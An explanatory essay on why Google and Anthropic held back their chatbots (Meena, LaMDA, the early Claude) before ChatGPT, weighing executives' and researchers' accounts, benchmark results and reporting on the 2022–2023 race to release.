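In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the messages people sent it. Users deliberately fed it racist material, and it soon expressed support for Hitler and genocide. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Some Google employees had Tay in mind while De Freitas was still refining Meena, and MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, thinks Google's executives were determined not to repeat Microsoft's mistake. Meta's BlenderBot had similar trouble with users in the summer of 2022, which probably added to the worry.

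A dispute inside Google also made language models a sensitive subject there. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of these models. They argued that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them, that its training text often contains views harmful to marginalised people, and that training it uses huge amounts of electricity. Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove its employees' names. She said she would agree only if Google told her who had reviewed the paper, and in late 2020 she lost her job. Gebru said Google had fired her. Google denied this and said her research was not rigorous enough. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter of protest.

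MacKenzie finds it ironic that senior executives shared some of the paper's concerns. After the dispute, a scandal over LaMDA's replies would have looked like proof that Gebru had been right. But the dispute probably can't explain the original refusal to release Meena. Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so the decision he described most likely came before the dispute.

Google's leaders explained their caution to staff at a company-wide meeting in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out. CNBC obtained an account of the meeting, which other outlets then reported. One employee asked whether ChatGPT represented a "missed opportunity" for Google, which had already built LaMDA. Dean said that chat "really strikes a need that people seem to have", as 9to5Google (2022) reported, but immediately raised its problems. These included bias, toxic replies and chatbots' tendency to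 "make stuff up" when they are unsure, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. He and Pichai argued that a mistake by a Google chatbot could damage people's trust in the company's other products. Entrepreneur reported Dean's argument that Google therefore had to move more conservatively than a small startup.

Shazeer gives nearly the same explanation as Dean. He told a16z that there is "just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Dean was defending Google's caution and Shazeer had resigned because of it, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either statement alone. SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023) quotes John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, explaining that Google had hesitated because nobody wants to release a system that says things that are wrong or "sometimes says toxic things".

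Google's concern for its reputation also explains the refusals that its principles don't. A limited release to researchers poses little danger to the public, but one screenshot from it is enough for a newspaper story. AI Test Kitchen limited users to set tasks, which gave them far fewer ways to get an embarrassing reply out of LaMDA.

### Did Google want to protect search advertising?

Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and current and former employees told the Journal that executives were wary of what public AI demos might do to that business. Executives may have feared that a bad chatbot would hurt Google's reputation and make people trust its search results less. Or they may have feared that a good one would answer questions so well that people stopped looking at pages of links and advertisements, in which case Google would have been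 holding back a product because it was too good.

The clearest testimony for the second reason comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who worked to launch LaMDA before leaving to co-found a rival, Inflection AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI* quotes him as saying that probably half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics". They objected that LaMDA would never be safe, would always invent facts and would undermine the search business. The other half thought it could be the future of search. Suleyman now runs the AI division of Microsoft, which owns Google's competitor Bing. He mentions the search business as one objection among several and doesn't claim that it decided the matter.

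Google also worried about publishers, because a paragraph that condenses many websites gives readers less reason to visit any of them. The company already had long-running disputes with news organisations. Executives said internally that AI answers in search results had to avoid upsetting website owners, partly by including links. This concern limited how Google could use LaMDA in Search but did not prevent it from releasing a separate chatbot for casual conversation.

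Google was also working on the product that, under this theory, it would have suppressed. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, told the Journal that the company had been demonstrating search with generated answers internally since early 2022. The generated answers seemed most useful for questions with no single right answer, which Google calls NORA queries. These demonstrations did not commit Google to releasing anything, but they are hard to reconcile with a decision by its leaders to keep chatbots away from search.

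The timing fits the revenue theory fairly well. While no rival offered the public a good chatbot, Google lost little by withholding its own to protect its search business. Once ChatGPT was available, people could use it in place of some searches, so withholding LaMDA no longer protected much. But the reputation theory predicts the same change, because a chatbot's mistakes are less shocking when people have already seen another company's chatbot make them. No internal document has come to light showing that an executive blocked Meena or LaMDA to protect advertising revenue, so the revenue theory remains plausible but unproven.

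### Wrong answers and the cost of giving them

LaMDA did invent facts, as Google's own tests had shown. People who used tools built on it told the Journal that some of these tools had recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Reid compared language models to a child who makes up a plausible answer because an adult seems to expect one.

Dean told Patel that Google looked at the problem "from a search perspective". Ideally, a search engine gives the right answer every time, and the chatbots were nowhere near that. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, made much the same point, telling O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine".

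LaMDA's tendency to make things up was a good reason to keep it out of Search, but not to keep it from everybody. Google's executives were right about how often the models were wrong but overestimated how much people would mind. ChatGPT also made things up, and people used it anyway, often for tasks that didn't depend on facts. Dean said Google had not quite appreciated how useful chatbots could be for things people don't use a search engine for, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a piece of text.

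Cost is a plausible reason, but it is hard to document. LaMDA's extra drafts and searches made its answers more expensive. If an answer cost one cent, to take an illustrative figure, and each of Assistant's 500 million users asked one question a day, Google would have spent $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year, on a product with no obvious revenue. Pichai described a similar problem on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. When Google's speech recognition began to work well, the company didn't have enough chips to offer it to two billion people, which helped push it to design its own.

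None of the executives quoted here gives cost as a reason for withholding Meena or LaMDA, and Google could easily have afforded a demo for a few thousand people. Cost did affect which model Google released, and probably how widely. Google chose a smaller LaMDA for Bard because it needed less computing power, and Thillien thought ChatGPT couldn't threaten Google's search business because its answers were too expensive to produce.

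### Did Google simply underestimate chatbots?

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at a Stanford event in December 2025 that the company "for sure messed up", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. He said Google did not take the transformer seriously enough after publishing it in 2017, did not invest enough in computing power for larger models, and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things".

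His charge of underinvestment fits the earlier years better than the later ones. Shazeer told Patel that Google Brain, one of the company's AI labs, used to give roughly every researcher one credit for computer chips, which they could pool. He compared this to a universal basic income and thought it encouraged people to drop bad ideas, but it's an awkward way to gather enough computing power for one very large model. By 2022, Google had put enormous computing power into PaLM but still had no chatbot that the public could use freely.

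Google had also found another profitable use for the transformer in its search engine. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that two language models built on it, BERT and MUM, had produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality of the period. At the December 2022 meeting, Dean said Google was using language models "under the covers", where users didn't see them, and wanted to feature them more prominently. According to MacKenzie, Niki Parmar, one of the transformer's inventors, told the Financial Times that Google preferred to "optimise for the existing products". With such a large business to improve, Google could easily postpone a chatbot that would have to start from nothing.

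ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI as well as Google. But Pichai thinks OpenAI had one useful clue because it could see people using its models for programming through GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. The improvement from one GPT model to the next may have been more obvious there than in ordinary conversation, and he said "maybe there was a signal we were missing".

But if Google's executives underestimated chatbots, they did so after some of their best researchers had told them otherwise. De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues for years that chatbots would transform how people searched and used computers. Google's employees also liked talking to Meena, and the Assistant team was interested enough to test LaMDA.

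Managers who underestimate a product are also less willing to accept its risks. A manager who expects a chatbot to be an amusing toy has little reason to risk the company's name on it, even if a scandal is unlikely. The same risk may look worth taking if the manager expects hundreds of millions of people to find the chatbot useful. Every decision depended on both underestimation and fear, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to each.

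### What the speakers have to gain

Nearly all of these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success. An earlier one comes from Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, who talked to the Associated Press about four weeks before ChatGPT's release. He said that Google did not want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls", at least "not at this stage". He also admitted that it was "a little bit annoying sometimes" to watch others get the attention for technology that Google had helped develop. Because his statement predates ChatGPT, it is good evidence that Google's caution was not an excuse made up later.

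Those who spoke afterwards all had something at stake.

| Speaker | Position at the time | Main explanation | What he gains from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean, December 2022 | Head of AI at Google | Mistakes would damage trust in Google | Reassures worried staff about a policy he had helped to carry out |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founder of Character.AI | Large companies avoid risk to their brands | Makes the case for his startup to investors |
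| Blake Lemoine, 2023 | Engineer fired by Google | Google needed time for safety work and heeded his warnings | Makes his warnings look important |
| Gaurav Nemade, 2023 | Former product manager | Google would have kept waiting without OpenAI | Makes his old project look ahead of its time |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Head of AI at Microsoft | Sceptics feared for safety and for search | Makes a competitor look timid |
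| Sundar Pichai, 2025 and 2026 | Chief executive of Google | The chatbot was not good enough yet | Makes the delay look short and sensible |
| Sergey Brin, December 2025 | Co-founder of Google | Too little investment and too much fear | Blames a period when others ran the company, and makes its recovery look like a correction |

Some of the statements are more credible because they went against the speaker's interest. Lemoine had reason to resent Google, yet he told Futurism that it was acting in a way it believed was safe and responsible. Dean admitted to Patel that Google had overlooked what chatbots were good for. Shazeer, who later returned to Google according to Gulf News, sat beside Dean in that interview. When asked whether Google should have kept the transformer secret, he did not repeat his complaint about brand risk, but said that the company had probably needed to see how big the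 opportunity was, often from what other companies were doing.

Brin blames Google for being too frightened and not investing enough, while Pichai puts more of the blame on the model. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that AI Test Kitchen was a constrained form of LaMDA because Google had no complete version trained with RLHF. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He also acknowledged that Google, with its background in search, may have set a higher bar for quality than others did.

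Google's January 2022 paper on LaMDA supports the first part of Pichai's account, since the training it describes did not include full RLHF. His claim about toxicity is harder to check. Fine-tuning had improved LaMDA's safety score, but Pichai did not say which version he saw or when, and nobody published a score for ChatGPT on the same test.

Even if he is right about the model, the missing training was partly Google's choice. OpenAI's customers were already using InstructGPT in January 2022, so the method was no secret, and Google had the researchers and chips to copy it. If Google had badly wanted to release a chatbot that year, it would have had a strong reason to do that. LaMDA may have been unready in 2022 partly because Google's leaders had declined for two years to turn it into a public product.

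The speakers disagree most about what would have happened without ChatGPT. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Pichai saying in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Six months after that, on Cheeky Pint, he imagined another universe in which Google had shipped it about nine months later. Lemoine thinks OpenAI did not change Google's course at all. Nemade believes Google would have kept withholding the technology if OpenAI had not forced it to act, according to Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*.

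Executives' statements at the time fit Nemade's version somewhat better. In November 2022, Ghahramani gave no hint that a general chatbot was about to appear, and Google was still planning new restricted tasks for AI Test Kitchen. Dean told staff in December that the company was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", but the published reports of the meeting give no launch date. This isn't conclusive, because executives keep launch plans secret, but it means that the short delay Pichai describes rests on his word.

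### The four-month objection

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. If LaMDA was too unsafe and inaccurate to release in 2022, critics can reasonably ask what had changed by then. Under a fixed standard, Google would have kept a chatbot with the same faults private regardless of what OpenAI did.

Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that because there was now so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. Pichai said at the October 2025 event that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted", and that before then people would not have been comfortable with Google releasing such a product.

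*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 Washington Post report based on interviews with 11 current and former employees, describes how Google relaxed its requirements for launching experimental AI tools to small groups and wrote new measures and priorities for areas such as fairness. When employees questioned the plans for Bard at a company-wide meeting in March 2023, their managers told them that Bard was not search, Fortune (2023) reported. A product that isn't a search engine doesn't have to be as accurate as one, and Google could have made the same distinction for Meena in 2020.

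Improvements to LaMDA may partly explain Google's change of policy. Google said it had made the model safer and more accurate over the years, and Lemoine described two years of work on its biases and invented facts. But such work usually brings gradual improvement, and Google's policy changed quickly. In December 2022 James Manyika, a senior vice president, was still publicly warning of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). Google announced Bard about two months later.

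The objection helps show which of Google's concerns mattered most, though it does not prove that they were insincere. A biased or false reply does a user about the same harm whether or not a competitor's chatbot is already giving similar ones, so concern for users alone gave Google little reason to change its standard when ChatGPT appeared. The risk to Google's reputation, however, fell because millions of people had learned that chatbots make mistakes and had kept using them. Some risk remained, and Bard's poorly received first demonstration damaged Google's reputation in February 2023.

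## Why did Anthropic not release Claude in 2022, and what did that achieve?

Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before ChatGPT appeared, and kept it for safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he feared starting a race between AI companies and wanted more time to make such systems safe. Withholding Claude probably delayed that race by a few months at most, and rumours about Claude may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner than planned. In the few published tests, Anthropic's 2022 models did not outperform the models OpenAI was selling, but nobody has published a test of the early Claude.

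### When did Anthropic train the first Claude?

The earliest account is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, a strategy statement dated 8 March 2023, six days before Claude's public launch. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, puts the decision in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude. ChatGPT followed "some three months later".

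Amodei's later statements are less exact. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic had delayed the release by "roughly six months". In February 2026, he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that an early version had existed before ChatGPT but did not name a month, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026).

| Account | What it says about the first Claude | Time before ChatGPT |
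|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Trained in spring 2022 | Six to nine months |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Just finished training in summer 2022 | About three months |
| Amodei, early 2025 | Release delayed by about six months, so ready around September 2022 | Two to three months |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Existed in 2022, before ChatGPT | Not given |

These dates don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot's training may not end on a single day. Anthropic's researchers were updating their experimental assistants about once a week in early 2022, so there may have been a first Claude in the spring and a much better one by August. If so, Anthropic and Perrigo are both right, and the six months run from the decision not to release Claude. The accounts don't include an explanation for the different dates, however. Anthropic's date for the training is the best available, because the company wrote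 it down within a year.

If ChatGPT was the first public chatbot as good as the early Claude, public chatbots took about three months to catch up by Perrigo's date and six to nine months by Anthropic's. Anthropic implied that it took longer. It wrote in March 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude once publicly available models had come closer to it, which suggests that Claude had been well ahead and might still have been slightly ahead. Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude.

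### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they doubted its leaders took safety seriously enough. They believed some dangers would appear only in very capable models, so they needed to build such models to study them. But a company that builds powerful models and shows them off also encourages others to build them. Anthropic called this a "difficult trade-off" and said it generally did not publish research that made AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

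Amodei said Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 because releasing it might "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He described the situation that year to Kamath as a "one-time overhang", in which a few companies could see how powerful language models had become but the public and most investors could not. The first good chatbot to reach the public would change that, bringing money to every company that could build a rival and giving each a reason to train larger models and spend less time testing them. Amodei had also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was unsure of Claude's safety properties because the technology was so new.

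Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. Suppose two companies each have an unreleased chatbot. Using invented values, each gets 3 if both wait. If only one releases, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both release, they race and each gets 1. A company does better by releasing whether the other waits (5 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0), so both release and end up worse off than if both had waited. Amodei said he wanted to change the incentives so that companies would not face this choice. But Anthropic waited in secret in 2022, so OpenAI had no public example of restraint to follow.

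All these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, and they make Anthropic look good. When Amodei told the story in 2025, the interviewer had just asked him to answer cynics who thought the company's mission was marketing. In 2026 he told it to persuade Kamath that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. The reasons given have also changed a little. In 2023 Anthropic cited prioritizing safety research and not accelerating progress, while the later interviews gave more prominence to the fear of starting a race. These reasons are reasonably compatible, and Anthropic had written about the danger of competitive races in general by March 2023.

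Perrigo thought the decision not to release Claude had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei believes it gave away the lead in consumer AI. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be. The night before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that it would get no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. Amodei probably knew he was giving up publicity and investment, but he can hardly have known that a chatbot would become the fastest-growing consumer app in history.

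Anthropic may also have had practical reasons to wait. ChatGPT's sign-ups overwhelmed OpenAI's servers, even though OpenAI had several times as many employees as Anthropic and a wealthy partner in Microsoft. Each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents, which added up to millions of dollars a week, and Anthropic would have struggled to pay that in 2022. But it could still have sold access through an API or admitted people from a waitlist, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, so cost alone does not explain why it released nothing.

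### Anthropic's research assistants

The best evidence of what Anthropic could build in spring 2022 is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022). The paper describes an assistant with 52 billion parameters, well under half as many as LaMDA. Anthropic trained it with RLHF, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

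Crowdworkers chatted with the model and asked for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question, editing a document or planning something. At each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, other crowdworkers tried to make the model use offensive language or help with something harmful, such as a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues used these choices for RLHF and gave the crowdworkers improved versions of the model roughly every week, so that they compared replies from the best version so far.

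The two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflicted. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, presumably because complying with a bad request looks helpful. An assistant trained only to be harmless might avoid the user's question altogether. Training on both kinds of data together produced an assistant that was nearly always willing to help but politely refused harmful requests, and larger models balanced the two aims better than small ones.

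To compare versions, the researchers converted people's choices into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. Under the usual formula, if model A's rating is d points higher than model B's,

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

The researchers also hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives excellent answers, then asked crowdworkers to choose between the writers' replies and the model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's about 57% of the time, a lead of about 49 Elo points. That was a strong result for the spring of 2022, but Bai and colleagues warned against reading too much into it, because nobody was trying to trip up the model, the conversations did not necessarily resemble real work, and the crowdworkers may have had trouble spotting confident mistakes.

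After RLHF, the large models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before on standard tests when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some. The smaller models got worse. RLHF also improved the programming of models already fine-tuned on computer code.

None of this measures the gap between Anthropic's assistant and other companies' systems. Bai and colleagues ran their assistant on prompts from the LaMDA and InstructGPT papers and printed its replies, but did not have people rate them against the other models' replies. They avoided picking flattering samples by generating 17 replies to each prompt and printing the one their reward model ranked in the middle.

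Anthropic also published the helpfulness data and explained that only three steps were essential: collecting people's choices, training the reward model and applying RLHF. It never identified any of these assistants as Claude, but a competitor who read the paper learned that a fairly small model could become a very good assistant, and roughly how to make one.

### Stanford's test

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues at Stanford compared 30 language models, including an unreleased Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, one of three closed models in the test. Given five worked examples in each prompt, Anthropic's model ranked third for accuracy, behind text-davinci-002 and a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size. It also ranked in the top three for fairness and for robustness, which measures how well a model copes with changes such as typing errors.

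Anthropic's model ranked third overall, but large gaps separated it from other models on some tests. In the table below, "at most" marks tests for which Liang and colleagues' summary gives only an upper limit on the model's result.

| Test | text-davinci-002 (public) | Anthropic's model (withheld) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 62.0% | 36.2% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 35.0% | At most 16% |
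| Artificial reasoning puzzles in ordinary language | 65.1% | At most 29.4% |
| Questions designed to reveal social bias (BBQ) | 89.5% | At most 40% |

On TruthfulQA, Anthropic's model came second, 26 points behind the top model. Its size also seems to have limited its recall of facts. It got 28.7% right on Natural Questions, a factual test, compared with 38.5% for the Microsoft and Nvidia model, although the two scored about the same on most other tests. Liang and colleagues thought Anthropic's model did so well for its size because of its extra training. It and OpenAI's models were the only ones in the comparison trained to follow instructions in this way.

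The Anthropic model and text-davinci-002 were both good at writing realistic headlines in support of a given claim, which could help someone spread disinformation. Because text-davinci-002 was already on sale, the results suggest that Anthropic's caution may have done little to protect the public from this risk.

It is unclear how closely the model in Stanford's test resembled the early Claude. Liang and colleagues trace it to a 2021 Anthropic paper, so it may have been older. They also measured short answers to set questions, whereas Anthropic had trained its assistants for long conversations. According to Perrigo, Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Either it was much better than the model Stanford tested, or Amodei was impressed by how well it talked and helped, which Stanford's tests barely measured. OpenAI's customers had no assistant quite like that in the summer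 of 2022. They could buy a model that followed instructions, but OpenAI had not yet put one into a public chatbot.

The Claude released in March 2023 was different again, because Anthropic had kept working on its models. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) starts from models pretrained in the same way as those in the April paper. It first uses RLHF to make them helpful, then replaces human judgements about which replies are harmful with feedback from a model guided by a short list of written principles. Amodei has said that Anthropic trained Claude on such principles. The released Claude therefore probably descends from the assistants of spring 2022, with up to a year of extra work, so its quality does not show what Anthropic was holding back that summer.

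### Did rumours of Claude hurry ChatGPT?

In mid-November 2022 an executive told OpenAI's staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, according to a February 2023 New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023). The order confused some employees, who had spent the year preparing GPT-4 for a planned launch in early 2023 with a few chatbots. Three people with knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that some of its leaders worried that "rival companies" would upstage them by releasing chatbots first. The leaders also hoped that feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. The staff updated an unreleased OpenAI chatbot, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later.

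A Reuters investigation from June 2026, which Inside Retail republished, named the rivals that Roose had not. Four people familiar with the matter said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot had reached OpenAI in mid-November and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ordered staff in response to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. Two groups at OpenAI were already working on something similar, one on a "super-assistant" and the other, under co-founder John Schulman, on a chat interface. OpenAI had considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

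Two news organisations, reporting more than three years apart, give the same month, the same two-week deadline and nearly the same original plan. OpenAI very likely hurried, partly because it feared competitors. It is less certain that the competitor was Anthropic. All the sources are anonymous, some may have talked to both outlets, and OpenAI declined to comment to Roose. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were bitter rivals preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have affected how people remembered the start of the rivalry. Roose also refers to more than one competitor, which could include Google, which had been showing off its own chatbot since 2021.

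How the rumour might have spread is also uncertain. *Timeline of Anthropic*, a page on the Timelines wiki, says that some partners and researchers had access to Claude in late 2022, so plenty of people could have talked about it. In 2023, three years before Reuters published its account, a commenter on a forum for AI safety researchers guessed, with only 30% confidence, that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

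### Did waiting slow the race?

Amodei told Kamath that "the world probably gained a few months". Whether it did depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done.

| What Anthropic does | First popular chatbot | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Releases Claude in September 2022 | Claude, September 2022 | Two to three months earlier |
| Builds Claude, withholds it, and rumours spread | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | |
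| Never builds Claude, or keeps it completely secret | An OpenAI assistant with GPT-4, perhaps March 2023 | Three and a half months later |

Withholding Claude delayed the race by the two or three months in the first row. This assumes the public would have taken to Claude as it did to ChatGPT, which is far from certain for a chatbot from an unknown company. If Claude had attracted only a few enthusiasts, the race might not have started until OpenAI released ChatGPT, and withholding Claude would have changed very little.

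By building Claude, Anthropic may have brought the race forward by over three months. This assumes that the Reuters account is right about the rumours and that OpenAI would have kept to its March plan if it hadn't heard them. Anthropic had written that it must do everything it could to avoid safety-motivated research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. If Reuters is right, something very like that happened in November 2022, even though Anthropic had released nothing.

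OpenAI still chose to launch, and Anthropic's defenders on the forums say OpenAI should bear the responsibility. They think Anthropic deserves credit for resisting the normal incentives, since an early release could have won it fame and investors. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, took a similar view in a paper she co-wrote in 2023. She discussed how a company can show it is serious about safety by giving up something valuable, which a company that was only pretending would be unlikely to do. She wrote that by waiting until someone else had released a comparable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

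Anthropic's decision not to release Claude became known too late to serve as a signal to competitors in 2022, but it later helped the company's reputation. Perrigo found that many people who worry about AI safety came to see Anthropic as a company that put safety before money, and he thought this reputation was mostly intact in 2024.

The value of the time gained is also hard to establish. Anthropic used some of it to develop constitutional AI, which it says only works on large models, and it published the method for others to use. But Amodei has also said that companies don't know what a model can do until a million people are using it. On that view, a few more months of internal testing would have found some of Claude's problems and missed many others. ChatGPT's release also alerted politicians to risks that Amodei had worried about for years, and by July 2023 he was testifying about them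 to the US Senate. He told Perrigo he suspected that withholding Claude had been right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

### The dispute over Anthropic's promises

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought its caution in 2022 was a lasting policy. According to the forum posts, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who helped fund Anthropic, believed it had committed to not advancing the frontier, meaning the most capable models anyone had built. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He came away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to act before catching up.

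If Gwern's memory is accurate, this is the only evidence from before ChatGPT of why Anthropic was holding Claude back, and it matches what Amodei said afterwards. The first two generations of Claude also fitted the policy, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of both. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Critics called this a broken promise. According to one of them, several Anthropic employees replied that staying behind the frontier was a general aim in the early years but never an explicit commitment.

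The critics' case depends mostly on what people remember of private conversations, and a listener can easily mistake a description of current plans for a promise. In March 2023, Anthropic said publicly that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which is much weaker than the promise the critics describe and would rule out very little. Amodei told Kamath in 2026 that the company tries not to make too many promises and tries to keep the ones it makes. Still, at least two well-informed people seem to have got the same impression, so Amodei probably did describe something like this policy. Neither investors nor prospective employees could easily tell how firm it was.

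Anthropic later committed in writing, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to release models above certain levels of capability until it has strong enough safety measures. This allows Anthropic to release first if the model is safe enough, whereas under the policy that Gwern remembered, the order of release mattered in itself. Perrigo quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, warning that voluntary processes of this kind "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

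### Anthropic and Google

Google and Anthropic both had a chatbot before ChatGPT, and both opened one to the public in March 2023. Google risked damaging its search engine's reputation, but Anthropic was a small research company that few people had heard of. An offensive reply from Claude would have embarrassed it for a week or so, while a successful launch could have made it famous. Fear for its reputation therefore explains Anthropic's decision much less well than Google's, which makes Amodei's account of his motives easier to believe.

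Google announced LaMDA on stage and published scores for it, so competitors knew what they might face. Anthropic published its methods and some of its data but did not announce Claude. This secrecy may have worried OpenAI's leaders more than an announcement would have, because they had to guess how good the rumoured chatbot was and how soon it would appear.

Anthropic also had a more consistent reason for changing its mind. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic had withheld its chatbot to avoid starting a race, and that this reason no longer applied once somebody else had started one. His other reason, that the systems needed more time to become safe, still applied after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic launched Claude three and a half months later, about a week before Google opened Bard.

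## What made Google release its models after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT gave Google more to lose by waiting and made a chatbot's mistakes less embarrassing. Google responded by lowering the standards a chatbot had to meet before release. Managers would have had little need to do this if better models had been enough to justify a release, though Google's models had probably improved by March 2023, and the company was already preparing some AI products before ChatGPT came out.

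### The code red

Sam Altman announced on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, that it had passed a million users. Analysts at the bank UBS later estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023. Google's executives had doubted for years that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, but ChatGPT's growth showed that many people would.

Google's management declared a "code red" before the end of December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times, drawing on an internal memo and audio recording. Pichai joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and changed the plans of many groups. Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products in time for its annual conference in May. It also asked some employees to make image generators like DALL-E. One executive described the effort as make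 or break for the company's future.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also became involved again. They had given up their daily roles in 2019 and since then had mostly visited to check on experimental projects. In December 2022 they met with executives several times at Pichai's invitation, according to a January 2023 New York Times article that Khaleej Times republished. They reviewed the company's AI plans, approved some of them and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into Search.

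The same article describes an internal slide presentation with plans to unveil more than 20 AI products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. To release products this quickly, Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and pressed the employees who check new technology for fairness and ethics to approve it sooner. Teams building AI would be able to do some of their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

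Google relaxed its standards less for the search demonstration than for its other products. For the demonstration, its priorities were to get facts right, keep users safe and remove misinformation. For the other products, it would try to limit toxic, dangerous or false output, for example by blocking certain words, but did not promise to prevent it.

### Bard's first week

In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest about $10 billion more in OpenAI. It was also preparing a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. The press had already reported this plan when Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023. Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. Fortune (2023) called Google's announcement a test launch because only trusted testers could use Bard at first.

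Google advertised Bard on Twitter with a short animation in which somebody asks which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's suggestions is that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger (2023), in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, reported that Reuters pointed out the error shortly before Google held an event about its AI plans on 8 February. According to The National (2023), Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and closed 7.68% down, wiping about $100 billion off the company's value.

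Google disappointed investors with more than a wrong fact about astronomy. At the event, it also gave no details of how or when it would put Bard into Search, a day after Microsoft had shown a chatbot working in Bing. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Coulter and Bensinger, thought Google had "fallen asleep" on using its AI in search and had then rushed to catch up. Dean had warned staff in December that a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust Google less, and the fall in the shares partly supports him. It also shows that being late had become expensive, though nobody can say how much of the $100 billion loss came from the mistake and how much from the delay.

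Google said the error showed why it needed rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with its trusted testers. On 21 March it opened Bard to the public in two countries, still using the smaller version of LaMDA.

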